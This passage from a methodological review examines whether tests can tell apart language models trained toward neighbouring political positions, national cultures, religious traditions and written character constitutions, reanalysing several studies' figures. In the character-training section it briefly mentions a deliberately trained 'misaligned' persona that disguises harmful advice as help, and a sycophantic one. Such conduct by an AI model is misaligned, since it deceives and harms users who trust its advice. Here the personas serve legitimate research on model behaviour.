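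A repeat with Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, gave weaker evidence. The judge rated the left-trained copy 0.087 to the left of the original and the right-trained copy 0.039 to the right, but it also rated the balanced copy 0.060 to the right, so right-leaning economics had no more effect than balanced economics on that test. The two copies did differ on the forced choices, where the right-trained copy chose left-wing options in 21% of its answers and the balanced copy in 32%.

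None of these tests separates neighbouring ideologies. The right-leaning training answers favoured free markets and low taxes, as both conservatives and libertarians do. The shift on criminal justice is some evidence that the model learned conservatism, since many libertarians want shorter prison sentences and legal drugs. A developer could test this by training two matched models, one on a conservative's answers about economics and the other on a libertarian's, and then asking both about drugs, policing and immigration.

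### Five positions instead of two

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) aimed to make finer distinctions than left and right. They trained separate models for five positions in US politics: progressive left, left, centre, right and conservative right. Positions on the same side differ mainly in willingness to compromise. For example, a progressive-left politician might want to ban fossil fuels immediately, while a left-wing one would phase them out over a decade.

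The researchers collected public statements by 447 politicians as training texts. They placed each politician on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), based on which bills the politician had sponsored and with whom, and divided the scale into five groups. They gave each statement its speaker's position, so statements at neighbouring positions could have much the same content.

Training had two stages. The first produced general left-wing, centrist and right-wing models from party platforms, bills and political questions. The second adapted the left-wing model into progressive-left and left versions, and the right-wing model into right and conservative-right versions. Comparing the two versions of either model is close to a comparison with a matched neighbour model, since they share their first stage. However, the amount of data was not matched, as the progressive-left version had 6,843 question-and-answer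 pairs and the left version had 3,743.

#### Ranking statements

In the first test, each model ranked five statements on an issue, one from each position. The researchers chose the sets of statements with this score:

score = sum over all pairs of (contradiction between the two statements × weight)

The weight for two positions is −1 if they are neighbours and otherwise the number of steps between them. A set therefore scores well if distant positions contradict each other and neighbouring ones do not. This removes many of the contrast items that would distinguish neighbours. A model that couldn't tell the progressive left from the left would lose few points on such a test.

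Paschalides and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the models' answers, where 1 means that two models ranked the statements identically. After fine-tuning, the correlation between the progressive-left and left versions of Mistral 7B was 0.70. The paper describes this as robust differentiation and cites the low *p*-value. But that *p*-value tests whether the correlation is zero, so a low value is evidence that the two models agree. To show that they differ, the researchers would need to find a lower correlation between them than between two models trained separately on the same position.

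The other figures are hard to interpret because the main text and the appendix disagree. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the correlation between the two left-wing versions is 0.45 in one and 0.32 in the other. For Llama-3 8B, the main text says fine-tuning made the two left-wing versions slightly more alike, but the appendix shows a fall from 0.77 to 0.51. In the appendix, the figure for the two right-wing versions rises from 0.45 to 0.78, which would mean fine-tuning made them harder to tell apart.

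#### Political quizzes

The second test used online quizzes such as the Political Compass. On its economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, the fine-tuned centrist models differed significantly from both the left and the right models. The progressive-left models averaged 7.4 points further left than the centrist models but only 1.0 point further left than the left models. That 1.0-point difference was not significant, and neither was the 1.9-point difference between the right and conservative-right models.

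Paschalides and colleagues give figures for five comparisons between models on the same political side after fine-tuning, across three quizzes, and none of the differences is significant. The models may still have learned different views, because the quizzes contain few questions that separate these positions. The centre may also have been easier to tell apart from the left and right because GPT-4o wrote the centrist texts for one of the training tasks, while the left-wing and right-wing texts came from real party platforms.

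#### Simulated votes

In the third test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and the researchers placed the models on the same scale as the politicians. The next table gives the distance between neighbouring positions, calculated from the published scores, for the fine-tuned models and for the original ones when a prompt named the position.

| Model | Progressive left to left | Right to conservative right |
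|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, prompted | 0.101 | 0.129 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 0.123 | 0.102 |
| Mistral, prompted | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.110 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3, prompted | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 0.014 | 0.168 |

Real neighbouring groups on the same side are roughly 0.13 to 0.15 apart. The models' 12 distances all have the right sign, which is the best evidence in the study that the models distinguish neighbours. But the average distance was 0.106 with a prompt and 0.098 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not separate neighbours any better than naming the position in a prompt. The two fine-tuned left-wing versions of Llama-3 voted almost alike.

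Paschalides and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning significantly improves "nuanced ideological alignment". Their results support this for distinguishing the centre from either side, but not for distinguishing neighbouring positions on the same side. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so a current model might do better.

### Votes in the European Parliament

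Real voting records provide a stricter test, because they show what each party did. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) asked language models to vote as 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. The prompt described the member, including their country, national party and European political group, and gave the speeches of the groups' representatives with names and parties removed.

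The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793. An F1 score combines precision and recall for one kind of vote (for, against or abstain), and the weighted version gives more weight to the more common kinds. Since 77% of the real votes were in favour, always predicting "for" would score 0.666. The difference between these two scores varies greatly between groups.

| Political group | Model | Always "for" |
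|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.521 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.768 |
| Social Democrats | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Renew (liberal) | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| European People's Party (centre right) | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 |

The model predicted Social Democrats and liberals best, but only because they usually vote in favour. Its largest gains over the simple rule were for the two groups furthest to the right, which oppose proposals more often. So much of the overall improvement comes from distinguishing groups at the edges of the parliament from those at its centre.

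The groups' published positions allow a direct comparison of neighbouring groups. The Social Democrats and the Greens differed on only five of the 47 proposals, and the model reproduced two of these differences, on national budget rules and digital identity. A simulation that always gave the Greens the Social Democrats' real position would have been right on 42 proposals. The liberals and the centre right differed on six proposals, and the model reproduced two of these differences, on abortion rights and nature restoration.

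Together, these make up four of the 11 differences between neighbours. In the other seven, the model predicted that both groups would vote in favour. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that little of the overall score depends on separating neighbours.

Kreutner and colleagues also report that national party was the most useful single fact about a member. In the smaller model they used for this experiment, the score was 0.681 with only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.718 with the name and European group. National party scored only 0.004 higher than European group, so most of what the party name added may have been information about the member's broad political position.

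*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) avoids one of these problems by testing equal numbers of votes for and against. The models read a member's speech and predicted the speaker's vote. Mistral Large was right 75% of the time, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B was right 67% of the time. Predicting the most common vote of the member's group in earlier data was right 65% of the time, and predicting the group's majority position on the same proposal was right 88% of the time.

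Anyone testing for specificity could add a third baseline, the neighbouring group's majority position on the same proposal. If that baseline were right 80% of the time for the Greens, a model that was right 82% of the time would show little knowledge of the Greens in particular. Yang and colleagues found that telling the models a speaker's political group helped most at the far left and far right, where a broad label is already informative.

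### Swiss Greens and Social Democrats

A high correlation with real politicians' positions can also come almost entirely from differences between blocs. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a left–right scale, compared with positions calculated from 1,000 of the council's votes between 2015 and 2019. The best method gave GPT-5 each member's party, committees and other roles, and three solved examples. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.96 with the positions calculated from votes.

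| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same score for every member | 2.29 |
| GPT-5, best method | 0.58 |
| The average of the member's party bloc | 0.33 |
| The average of the member's party | 0.30 |

Predicting each member's voting score from their party's average produced about half the error of the best model, even though this treats all members of a party as identical. The averages have an advantage because they were calculated from the same scores the model had to predict. Most of their accuracy comes from knowing a member's bloc (a party with its smaller allies), which reduces the error by 1.96. Knowing the exact party within the bloc reduces it by only another 0.03.

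The model distinguished the Greens from the Social Democrats, who were in a separate bloc, but it placed the Greens further left than they voted and the Social Democrats further right. Yuan and colleagues note that people often regard the Swiss Greens as more left-wing than the Social Democrats, but that in this period the Greens often moved toward the centre to win allies. The model may therefore have relied on the parties' reputations. It also had trouble placing individual Social Democrats, who varied more than it predicted.

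Correlating predicted scores with voting scores within each of these parties would show whether the model has learned anything about a member beyond the party label. The developer could also check whether the distance between the two parties' average predicted scores matches the distance between their average voting scores.

### Three Spanish leaders

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, November 2026) tested how simulated citizens react to politicians, rather than asking a model to imitate politicians. The study appeared before Spain's general election. It used 1,075 posts on X by Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX.

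OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b played 791 personas, each with a biography and a set of cultural or moral values. The personas judged every post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name, regardless of who wrote it. Any difference between the four judgments therefore comes from the name. Each persona also placed itself on a left–right scale in a separate question. The table shows how much each name changed support for a post, on a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support).

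| Personas | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Every leader's name reduced support, but the name of the leader closest to a persona usually reduced it least. Feijóo and Abascal are the only two leaders from the same side. Right-wing personas preferred Feijóo's name to Abascal's by only 0.023 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.040), compared with 0.080 for Feijóo over Sánchez. Left-wing personas separated the two right-wing leaders by much more, 0.172. The model thus seems to distinguish the moderate right from the radical right mainly when it adopts a left-wing persona.

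Yeste and colleagues compared the personas' order of preference with 48 monthly surveys of real Spaniards, from April 2022 to October 2026. Among left-wing respondents, the order matched in every survey. Among right-wing respondents, it matched in all 28 surveys up to December 2024 but in only four of the 20 since then. In the other 16, right-wing respondents rated Abascal above Feijóo.

All the mismatches on the right therefore involve the pair from the same side. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024, which may explain why it missed the change. A test that compared only the left with the right would not have detected these mismatches. Parties on the same side compete for many of the same voters, so their relative popularity can change quickly while the broader division between left and right stays the same.

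The study tests the effect of a displayed name, not whether the personas can recognise who wrote a post. It also includes only one leader on the left, so it cannot show whether the model distinguishes PSOE from the parties to its left.

### Caricatures that are easy to identify

Models of two neighbouring parties may be easy to tell apart because they exaggerate the difference between the parties. Suppose 40% of real social democrats and 70% of real democratic socialists support public ownership of the railways. A developer trains two pairs of models and asks each model many times whether it supports public ownership of the railways.

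| | Social democracy: yes | Democratic socialism: yes | Correctly identified from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real supporters | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| First pair of models | 42% | 67% | 62.5% |
| Second pair of models | 10% | 95% | 92.5% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of answers from each ideology and a judge who labels every yes as democratic socialist. The first pair's answers are within 3 percentage points of those of real supporters of both ideologies, while the second pair's are off by 30 and 25 points. The first pair is therefore better for representing these people, although the second looks far better in a confusion matrix because a judge would confuse its answers less often.

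One way to detect exaggeration is to divide the distance between the models by the distance between the real groups:

exaggeration = distance between the models ÷ distance between the real groups

The ratio here is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83, for the first pair and 85 ÷ 30, or 2.8, for the second. Two models that are both too far left by the same amount could still have a ratio near 1, so the developer should also report how far each model is from its own group.

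By this measure, most of the fine-tuned models in the five-position study understated the distance between neighbours when they voted on bills. The original Mistral and Llama-3 models appeared to exaggerate their position when the prompt named it. According to the published percentiles, their left-wing versions were further left than every real politician in their group, and their right-wing versions were further right than every politician in theirs. Fine-tuning corrected this for both models. The evidence is uncertain because the appendix gives different averages for the real politicians, which would make the exaggeration much smaller.

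The instructions may have encouraged caricature, because they required all the models to have a "strong and unwavering political ideology" and to reflect only their political views. This suits the progressive left and the conservative right, which the study defines by their refusal to compromise, but it poorly suits the moderate positions, which differ from their neighbours in being willing to compromise.

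Simulated parties can also be too uniform. In the European Parliament study, the typical variance of votes within a political group was 0.08 for the simulated members and 0.10 for the real ones. This small difference makes the simulated groups slightly easier to tell apart than the real ones. A developer simulating a party should therefore compare both the average and the spread of the model's answers with those of real members.

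## National cultures, religions and general worldviews

Tests of national values usually compare a model's answers with a country's average answers to the same survey. If the country is close to the world average, a model can do well without knowing anything about it. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, where they asked ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. They used a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores each country on six dimensions, such as individualism and avoidance of uncertainty. The models' scores stayed near the middle of the scale for every country. They came closest to India's real scores, but only because those are near the average too.

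### The deviation ratio

Sukiennik and colleagues correct for this by taking into account how unusual each country is:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the world average ÷ model's distance from the country

Each distance is an average over the six dimensions, and the world average is the average of the 20 countries' real scores. Suppose country A is 4 points from the world average and country B is 24. If a model's scores are 5 points from A's real scores and 12 points from B's, its error is smaller for A. Its deviation ratio is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 for A and 24 ÷ 12 = 2 for B, so ranking by this ratio puts B ahead of A.

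A model that gave the world average for every country would have a ratio of 1, so 1 is a natural pass mark. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, and just above 1 for Japan, India and Spain. For the other 15 countries it was below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh, which means the world average would have been a better guess than the models' answers.

The ratio uses only the sizes of the distances, so it does not directly test whether a model departs from the average in the same direction as the country. The paper's formula also uses the country's distance from the world average as the numerator, while its text uses the model's distance. This difference matters, for example, on a single dimension where the world average is 50 and the country's real score is 70.

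| Model's score | Ratio using the country's distance | Ratio using the model's distance | Directional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The version in the text would rank a model that moved the wrong way, to 30, above one that stayed at the average. It would also give the highest score to the model that exaggerated most. The last column shows a measure that does test direction:

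directional share = sum of (model − world) × (country − world) ÷ sum of (country − world)²

The sums run over the dimensions. A share of 1 means the model is as far from the average as the country is, measured in the country's direction. A negative share means the model moves in the opposite direction. A model with a share of 1 can still differ from the country in other ways, so the developer should also report the distance between them.

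None of these measures shows whether a model has confused the country with a similar one. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used Hofstede's survey with eight models and six countries. Telling the models which country to represent brought seven of the eight closer to the requested countries overall. But when told to answer as French people, all eight were closer to the United States than to France. Summed over the six dimensions, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 60 points from the United States and 209 from France. The French instruction increased the models' combined distance from France by 14% and reduced their distance from the United States by 12%, as if the models had been told to represent a generic Western country.

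Part of this result may come from the scoring, because each dimension includes a constant that centres the scale. A different constant would shift every model's score by the same amount, possibly toward France. A developer can remove the constant by subtracting a model's scores when it answers as an American from its scores when it answers as a French person. If the model has learned how the two countries differ, the gap between its two sets of scores should resemble the gap between real French and American scores.

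### Another population as a yardstick

A second population can also provide a minimum standard for accuracy. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of Indians and Americans on 94 opinion questions on which the two countries differ. On its similarity scale, 1 means that two groups' answers have identical distributions. Indians and Americans scored 0.48 on average, so someone who used American results to predict Indian opinion would score 0.48.

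Seven of the 11 models did worse than that when they received the questions in English with no mention of a country. Their similarity to Indian opinion ranged from 0.23 for Gemma 7B to 0.47 for Llama 2 7B. Two of the seven, Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, were developed for India. The other four Indian models scored 0.54 to 0.61. The paper's claim that Americans are a better proxy for Indian values than any Indian model does not hold for these opinion questions. It comes from a separate test, which uses ten survey questions to place countries and models on a map of values.

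This standard is usually harder to beat than an untrained model. An untrained model may do badly because it gives extreme answers or gets the format wrong, and almost any further training might fix that. Americans already share many opinions with Indians, so to beat them a model usually has to capture something about Indian opinion that American opinion lacks. The published scores allow the two standards to be compared directly, because four of the Indian models were adapted from models that Agarwal and colleagues also tested.

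| Original and adapted model | Gain in similarity to India | Gain in similarity to the United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 to Sarvam-M | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 to Airavata | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 to Gajendra | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gemma to Aryabhatta | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

All four adapted models became more similar to Indian opinion, so a developer who measured only that would report four successes. But Sarvam-M moved just as far toward American opinion, and the two Llama adaptations moved toward it by most of the distance they had moved toward Indian opinion. On the map of values, asking the questions in Hindi similarly moved the Indian models about 18% closer to India, but mainly by moving them toward the United States, which is closer to India than they were.

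Even Aryabhatta's larger difference may not reflect knowledge of India. Indian answers about whether military rule would be a good way to govern were spread fairly evenly over the five possible responses, while 63% of Americans chose "very bad". Random answers to that question would have a similarity of nearly 0.9 to Indian opinion, far above the American yardstick. A model can therefore appear more Indian just by becoming less decisive. Two of the four models that exceeded the yardstick, Airavata and Gajendra, also performed near chance on questions about Indian and American etiquette. A developer should include random answers as another baseline.

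The choice of comparison population matters as much as the choice of neighbouring ideology. American opinion is far from Indian opinion, so a model that matches Indian opinion less closely than Americans do has done badly, but matching it more closely is only weak evidence of specifically Indian values. Pakistani or Bangladeshi opinion would probably be a stricter comparison. The choice of questions matters too. Agarwal and colleagues kept only those on which Indians and Americans had a similarity of 0.6 or less, which lowers the score a model has to beat but makes each question better at separating the two countries.

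### Which cultures models confuse

Errors can also show which countries a model represents as similar. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors inside three small open models while the models answered questions about everyday life in ten countries. For each layer of a model, the researchers trained a decoder, a language model that translates internal activations into sentences. They asked the decoder which culture the activations represented. The table lists the most common wrong answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

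| Correct culture | Most common wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Algeria | Japan, North Africa, France, Morocco, Middle East |
| Azerbaijan | Japan, Russia, Turkey, Kazakhstan, Caucasus |
| China | Japan, Asia, Australia, United States, South Korea |
| Ethiopia | Japan, Africa, South Africa, Kenya, United States |
| Greece | Japan, Italy, Spain, United States, United Kingdom |
| Indonesia | Japan, Asia, Australia, United States, China |
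| Iran | Japan, Middle East, Turkey, United States, China |
| South Korea | Japan, United States, Asia, China, Australia |
| Spain | Japan, France, United States, United Kingdom, Italy |
| United States | Japan, Western, United Kingdom, China, Canada |

Japan appears first in every row, so it is this model's default rather than a country similar to all ten. In Gemma 3 4B, the default is the United States. A developer who saw only the South Korean row might conclude that the model confuses Korea with Japan because the two are similar. To test that, they would have to check whether Japan appears more often for Korea than for Spain or Ethiopia.

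Many of the remaining errors are nearby countries or whole regions. The activations often represent a region before they represent a country, such as North Africa before Algeria or the Middle East before Iran. The correct country also appears at a later layer if it is less prominent in the training data. In Llama, China first appeared at layer 13 on average and Algeria at layer 22. A values test could record region and country separately, so that an answer typical of North Africa but not specifically of Algeria counts as knowledge of the cluster.

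These internal errors do not always appear in the model's answer. In one example, a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls first produced activations that the decoder described as Japanese, but the model then named a Korean pancake, hotteok. The study also tested knowledge of customs and food, which a model could have without knowing a country's values well. The decoders are themselves language models, so some of the preference for Japan may come from them rather than from the model being studied.

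### Whether religious benchmarks separate sister traditions

Religious traditions from the same family share most of their practical moral advice. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having a language model answer 50 ordinary pastoral questions from the texts of seven Protestant traditions, including Lutheran, Baptist and Methodist ones. All seven gave the same concrete advice on 78% of the questions. They differed in emphasis alone on 6% and in substance on 16%, mainly about the use of force, oaths, rules for the body and the calendar, and money and household matters. True disagreement may be higher, because the same family of models wrote and compared the answers and may have understated some differences.

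On these figures, only about eight of the 50 questions would clearly help tell a Lutheran model from a Baptist one. The table shows whether each of three benchmarks would penalise an answer that suits a closely related tradition better than the user's own.

| Benchmark | What the judge scores | Would a sister tradition's answer lose marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Israelsen and colleagues | How strongly the answer encourages a change of religion | No |
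| Kadous and colleagues | Whether the advice upholds the teaching of the user's tradition | Sometimes between separate banks of scenarios, but rarely within one |
| Chao | Doctrine and pastoral care, with special rules for named Christian traditions | Yes, on a small part of the test |

#### Comparing traditions in pairs

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on every conversion between 14 religious or non-religious identities, including Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni and Shiite. In each case, a simulated user who had always belonged to one group felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. A judge rated the reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

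For each religion, the researchers subtracted the average rating for leaving it from the average rating for joining it. The models tended to favour Catholicism and disfavour Jehovah's Witnesses, so they do not treat all Christian groups alike. But the scores do not measure whether a model understands what any group teaches. A model that told a prospective Catholic that confession was optional would receive the same rating as one that described confession correctly, if both were equally encouraging.

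The design could still be useful for studying closely related groups, because it tests every pair in both directions. However, only eight of the 182 conversions are between two of the three Christian groups or between the two Muslim groups listed above, so averages over all 14 groups are weak evidence of how models treat closely related ones. A developer could examine those eight separately and add questions on which the two groups in a pair disagree.

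#### Scenarios tied to a tradition's texts

Kadous and colleagues come closer to testing what a tradition teaches. They wrote 555 scenarios for seven religious traditions and, as a control, a secular philosophical one. Each scenario comes with guidance for the judge, based on sources such as the Catechism of the Catholic Church. In one scenario, a Catholic is deciding whether a dying father should receive medical assistance in dying. The guidance requires the answer to reject assisted dying, recommend palliative care and offer spiritual support.

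An answer that endorsed assisted dying would lose marks, but a conservative Protestant's answer might meet nearly all of these requirements. This scenario therefore distinguishes Catholic advice from secular advice better than from conservative Protestant advice. A scenario about remarriage after divorce could distinguish the two Christian traditions more clearly, because a Catholic answer would have to discuss annulment.

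The benchmark mostly avoids disputes within a tradition. The Sunni scenarios draw on a collection of sayings that people from different legal schools read. The guidance notes disagreements among Eastern churches without settling them, and it refers users to their own rabbi when Jewish authorities disagree. The Protestant scenarios cover only questions on which all seven traditions gave the same advice, so a Baptist answer to a Lutheran user would be correct.

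An earlier version of the test included 100 scenarios from six Protestant families but gave the models a single guide. Scores ranged from 0.79 on the Lutheran scenarios to 0.32 on the Methodist ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kadous and colleagues concluded that the test was measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and abandoned it. Differences in the scenarios' difficulty may explain part of the gap in scores. But a developer testing specificity needs a test that is sensitive to denomination, with a separate guide and standard for each one.

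The main results compare models' scores with and without information about the user's faith. On Catholic scenarios, the average score across five models rose from −0.02 to 0.36 when the prompt identified the user as a practising Catholic, and to 0.74 when it contained a one-page guide to Catholic counselling. These results do not show how much of the improvement is specifically Catholic. Adding a guide raised scores by 0.38 on the Catholic scenarios, but the secular scenarios also gained 0.27 from their own guide, so good instructions may help whatever the tradition. A stronger control would be to give the model an Eastern Christian guide for the Catholic scenarios and the Catholic guide for the Eastern Christian ones.

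In each conversation, the user also pushes back, for example by asking for practical advice without the religion. When the prompt had only named the faith, models often kept the practical advice but dropped the tradition's particular requirement. Models with the full guide were much more likely to keep it. In matched conversations with this kind of pushback, the model gave way without the guide but not with it in 424 cases, and the reverse happened in 54. This requirement is usually what distinguishes a tradition from similar ones, so a test that stops after the first answer may overstate how specific the model's advice will be in practice.

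#### Separating core and secondary doctrine

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) divides 120 Christian scenarios into primary doctrine, secondary doctrine, less certain matters and pastoral care. Primary doctrine includes beliefs that the historic churches share, such as the Trinity, while secondary doctrine covers matters they dispute, such as infant baptism. In a test of specificity, questions about primary doctrine show whether a model has learned the Christian cluster, and questions about secondary doctrine can show which part of it the model has learned.

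This benchmark penalises answers from a sister tradition. Judges can mark an answer as coming from the wrong tradition, and an answer that misrepresents a named tradition on secondary doctrine can score at most 74 out of 100. The rules also vary by tradition, so an answer to a Catholic, for example, loses marks if it treats the priesthood as a matter of private opinion, although many Protestants would accept that view.

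Only 16 of the 120 scenarios concern a single named tradition. Models scored about 90 on these when they had general instructions for religious questions. If a model gave the wrong tradition's answer every time and its score on these scenarios fell to 74, its benchmark average would drop by only about (90 − 74) × 16 ÷ 120, or 2.1 points. A developer should therefore report the 16 scenarios separately. Another 44 require a comparison between traditions, which tests whether a model can describe the differences but not whether it will follow one tradition consistently.

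The judges may also miss errors of this kind. Chao compared the panel of three judge models with GPT-5.4 playing reviewers from five Christian traditions. The panel's scores were higher in 92% of cases and averaged 9 points higher across all cases. The simulated reviewers also found 177 answers that blurred real disagreements and 162 that overstated a denomination's position, none of which the panel had marked. GPT-5.4 is also a language model, so its verdicts are not a reliable standard, but the gap is a good reason to have members of each tradition check the scores.

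### Four broad worldviews

The Social Worldview Taxonomy, published in 2025, is broader still. It describes models by four outlooks from a theory of culture that the anthropologist Mary Douglas helped to develop. Hierarchists value order and clear authority, egalitarians want power and resources shared, individualists prefer free competition, and fatalists think people have little control over events.

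This kind of label can distinguish a social democrat from a libertarian, but not from most other people on the left. Scores on all four outlooks give more information, as invented figures for two ideologies illustrate.

| | Hierarchy | Egalitarianism | Individualism | Fatalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social democrats | 45 | 80 | 35 | 20 |
| Democratic socialists | 35 | 85 | 25 | 20 |

Both groups are clearly egalitarian. If a trained model scored 45, 80, 35 and 20, that would be some evidence that it was closer to social democracy. But greens or left-leaning Catholics might have much the same profile, and none of the four scores measures the model's view of public ownership. Like Schwartz's circle, the taxonomy leaves out many of the institutional and factual disputes that divide similar worldviews. Finer scales within egalitarianism would help only if they covered those disputes.

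The taxonomy therefore works better as a check for broad side effects, such as a rise in fatalism after social-democratic training, than as a way to show that a model has learned one value system and not others of the same type.

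## Trained characters and constitutions

A newly written character, unlike a party or a religion, has no followers to survey, so researchers have to use its written description, often called a constitution, to decide which answers are right. They now have good ways to show that training changed a model's character, but they seldom check whether a similar constitution would have produced the same change.

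### Eleven characters in three models

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open method for training characters of this kind. They wrote 11 constitutions, most with about ten statements in the first person. Eight describe mainly a manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are more about values. The "flourishing" character is candid and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one is gentle and cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one disguises harmful advice as help. The researchers trained each character into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, in three steps:

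1. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the model in training answers them without it. Training then makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely.
2. The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as letters and biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.
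3. The researchers fine-tune the model on these texts.

Models' descriptions of themselves often fail to match how they behave, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits a model chooses to express. An instruction offers the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", drawn at random from a list of 144. The model has to adopt one without saying which, and then answers a real user's message. GLM 4.5 Air, now acting as the judge, decides which trait the answer shows. From 25,000 such judgments, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each trait, before and after training. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

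P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A trait with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91% of the time. The ratings are relative, so one trait can rise only if others fall. Training also spread the ratings much further apart, which means the models chose more consistently. Part of a large rise may reflect this overall consistency.

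### How far apart are "flourishing" and "loving"?

These two characters have the most similar values in the set. Training on either one made the models less inclined to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing character emphasized ethics more and flattery less, while the loving one was more contemplative and gentle. These differences match their constitutions, since the flourishing one says that harsh truths are sometimes necessary and the loving one rules out harshness. A good test item for telling them apart would therefore have a user ask for an opinion on a bad novel they have spent ten years writing.

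Maiya and colleagues present this as evidence that their test can tell similar characters apart. They chart the five largest rises and the five largest falls for each character, but they do not calculate how large the difference between the two characters is relative to the shift they share. The charts alone can mislead, because a trait that ranks fifth for one character and sixth for the other appears on only one chart, even if its rating changed by almost the same amount in both.

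The invented example below shows the missing calculation, which splits each pair of changes into a shared part and a specific part, as Xu and Sun did with steering vectors.

| Trait | Change after "flourishing" | Change after "loving" | Shared part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrogant | −320 | −300 | −310 | −10 |
| Indifferent | −200 | −240 | −220 | 20 |
| Ethical | 260 | 120 | 190 | 70 |
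| Gentle | 100 | 240 | 170 | −70 |
| Sycophantic | −180 | −40 | −110 | −70 |

specific share = sum of squared specific parts ÷ sum of all squared parts = 15,200 ÷ 236,800 = 6%

By this measure, 94% of the shift is common to both characters. The other 6% is still easy to detect. With 25,000 judgments, each trait appears in about 350 comparisons, so the difference between two models' ratings of a trait has a standard error of at least 26 points. Three of the traits differ by 140 points. Two characters can therefore be nearly identical overall but clearly distinguishable on a few traits, and a developer should report both facts.

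The specific part must also be larger than the difference between two models trained separately on the same constitution. Maiya and colleagues released all their trained models, so other researchers could calculate the specific share without new training.

In the study, the average rank correlation between the three models' trait ratings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the same constitution has a similar effect on different models. This does not show that the effect is specific to that constitution, because training on the flourishing one might move all three models toward nearly the same ranking.

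The correlation between a loving model and a flourishing one would settle this. Suppose the loving Llama and the loving Qwen correlate at 0.87. If the loving Llama and the flourishing Qwen correlate at 0.85, almost all of the agreement comes from what the two characters have in common. If they correlate at only 0.50, much of the agreement is specific to the loving character.

Some of the convergence may also be toward GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the first set of training answers for all three models and then judged the results. Hunter and colleagues found that models can take on the character of whichever model wrote their examples.

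### Recognising a character under pressure

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the characters survive attempts to remove them. They trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 characters had produced an answer, then added instructions such as "Respond naturally only" to 500 prompts. Averaged over the three models, the classifier was better at identifying trained characters than characters produced by a system prompt or a steering vector.

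In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, averaged over all 11 characters.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All three steps | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

There is no separate score for flourishing and loving, but the averages set a limit on how badly the classifier can have confused them. Even if it recognised the other nine characters perfectly, an average of 0.95 requires these two to average about 0.73:

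(11 × 0.95 − 9) ÷ 2 = 0.725

Choosing between the two at random would give 0.5, so the classifier must have distinguished them to some extent in Llama and Gemma. The same calculation gives 0.23 for Qwen, so its average is compatible with the classifier being unable to distinguish them at all.

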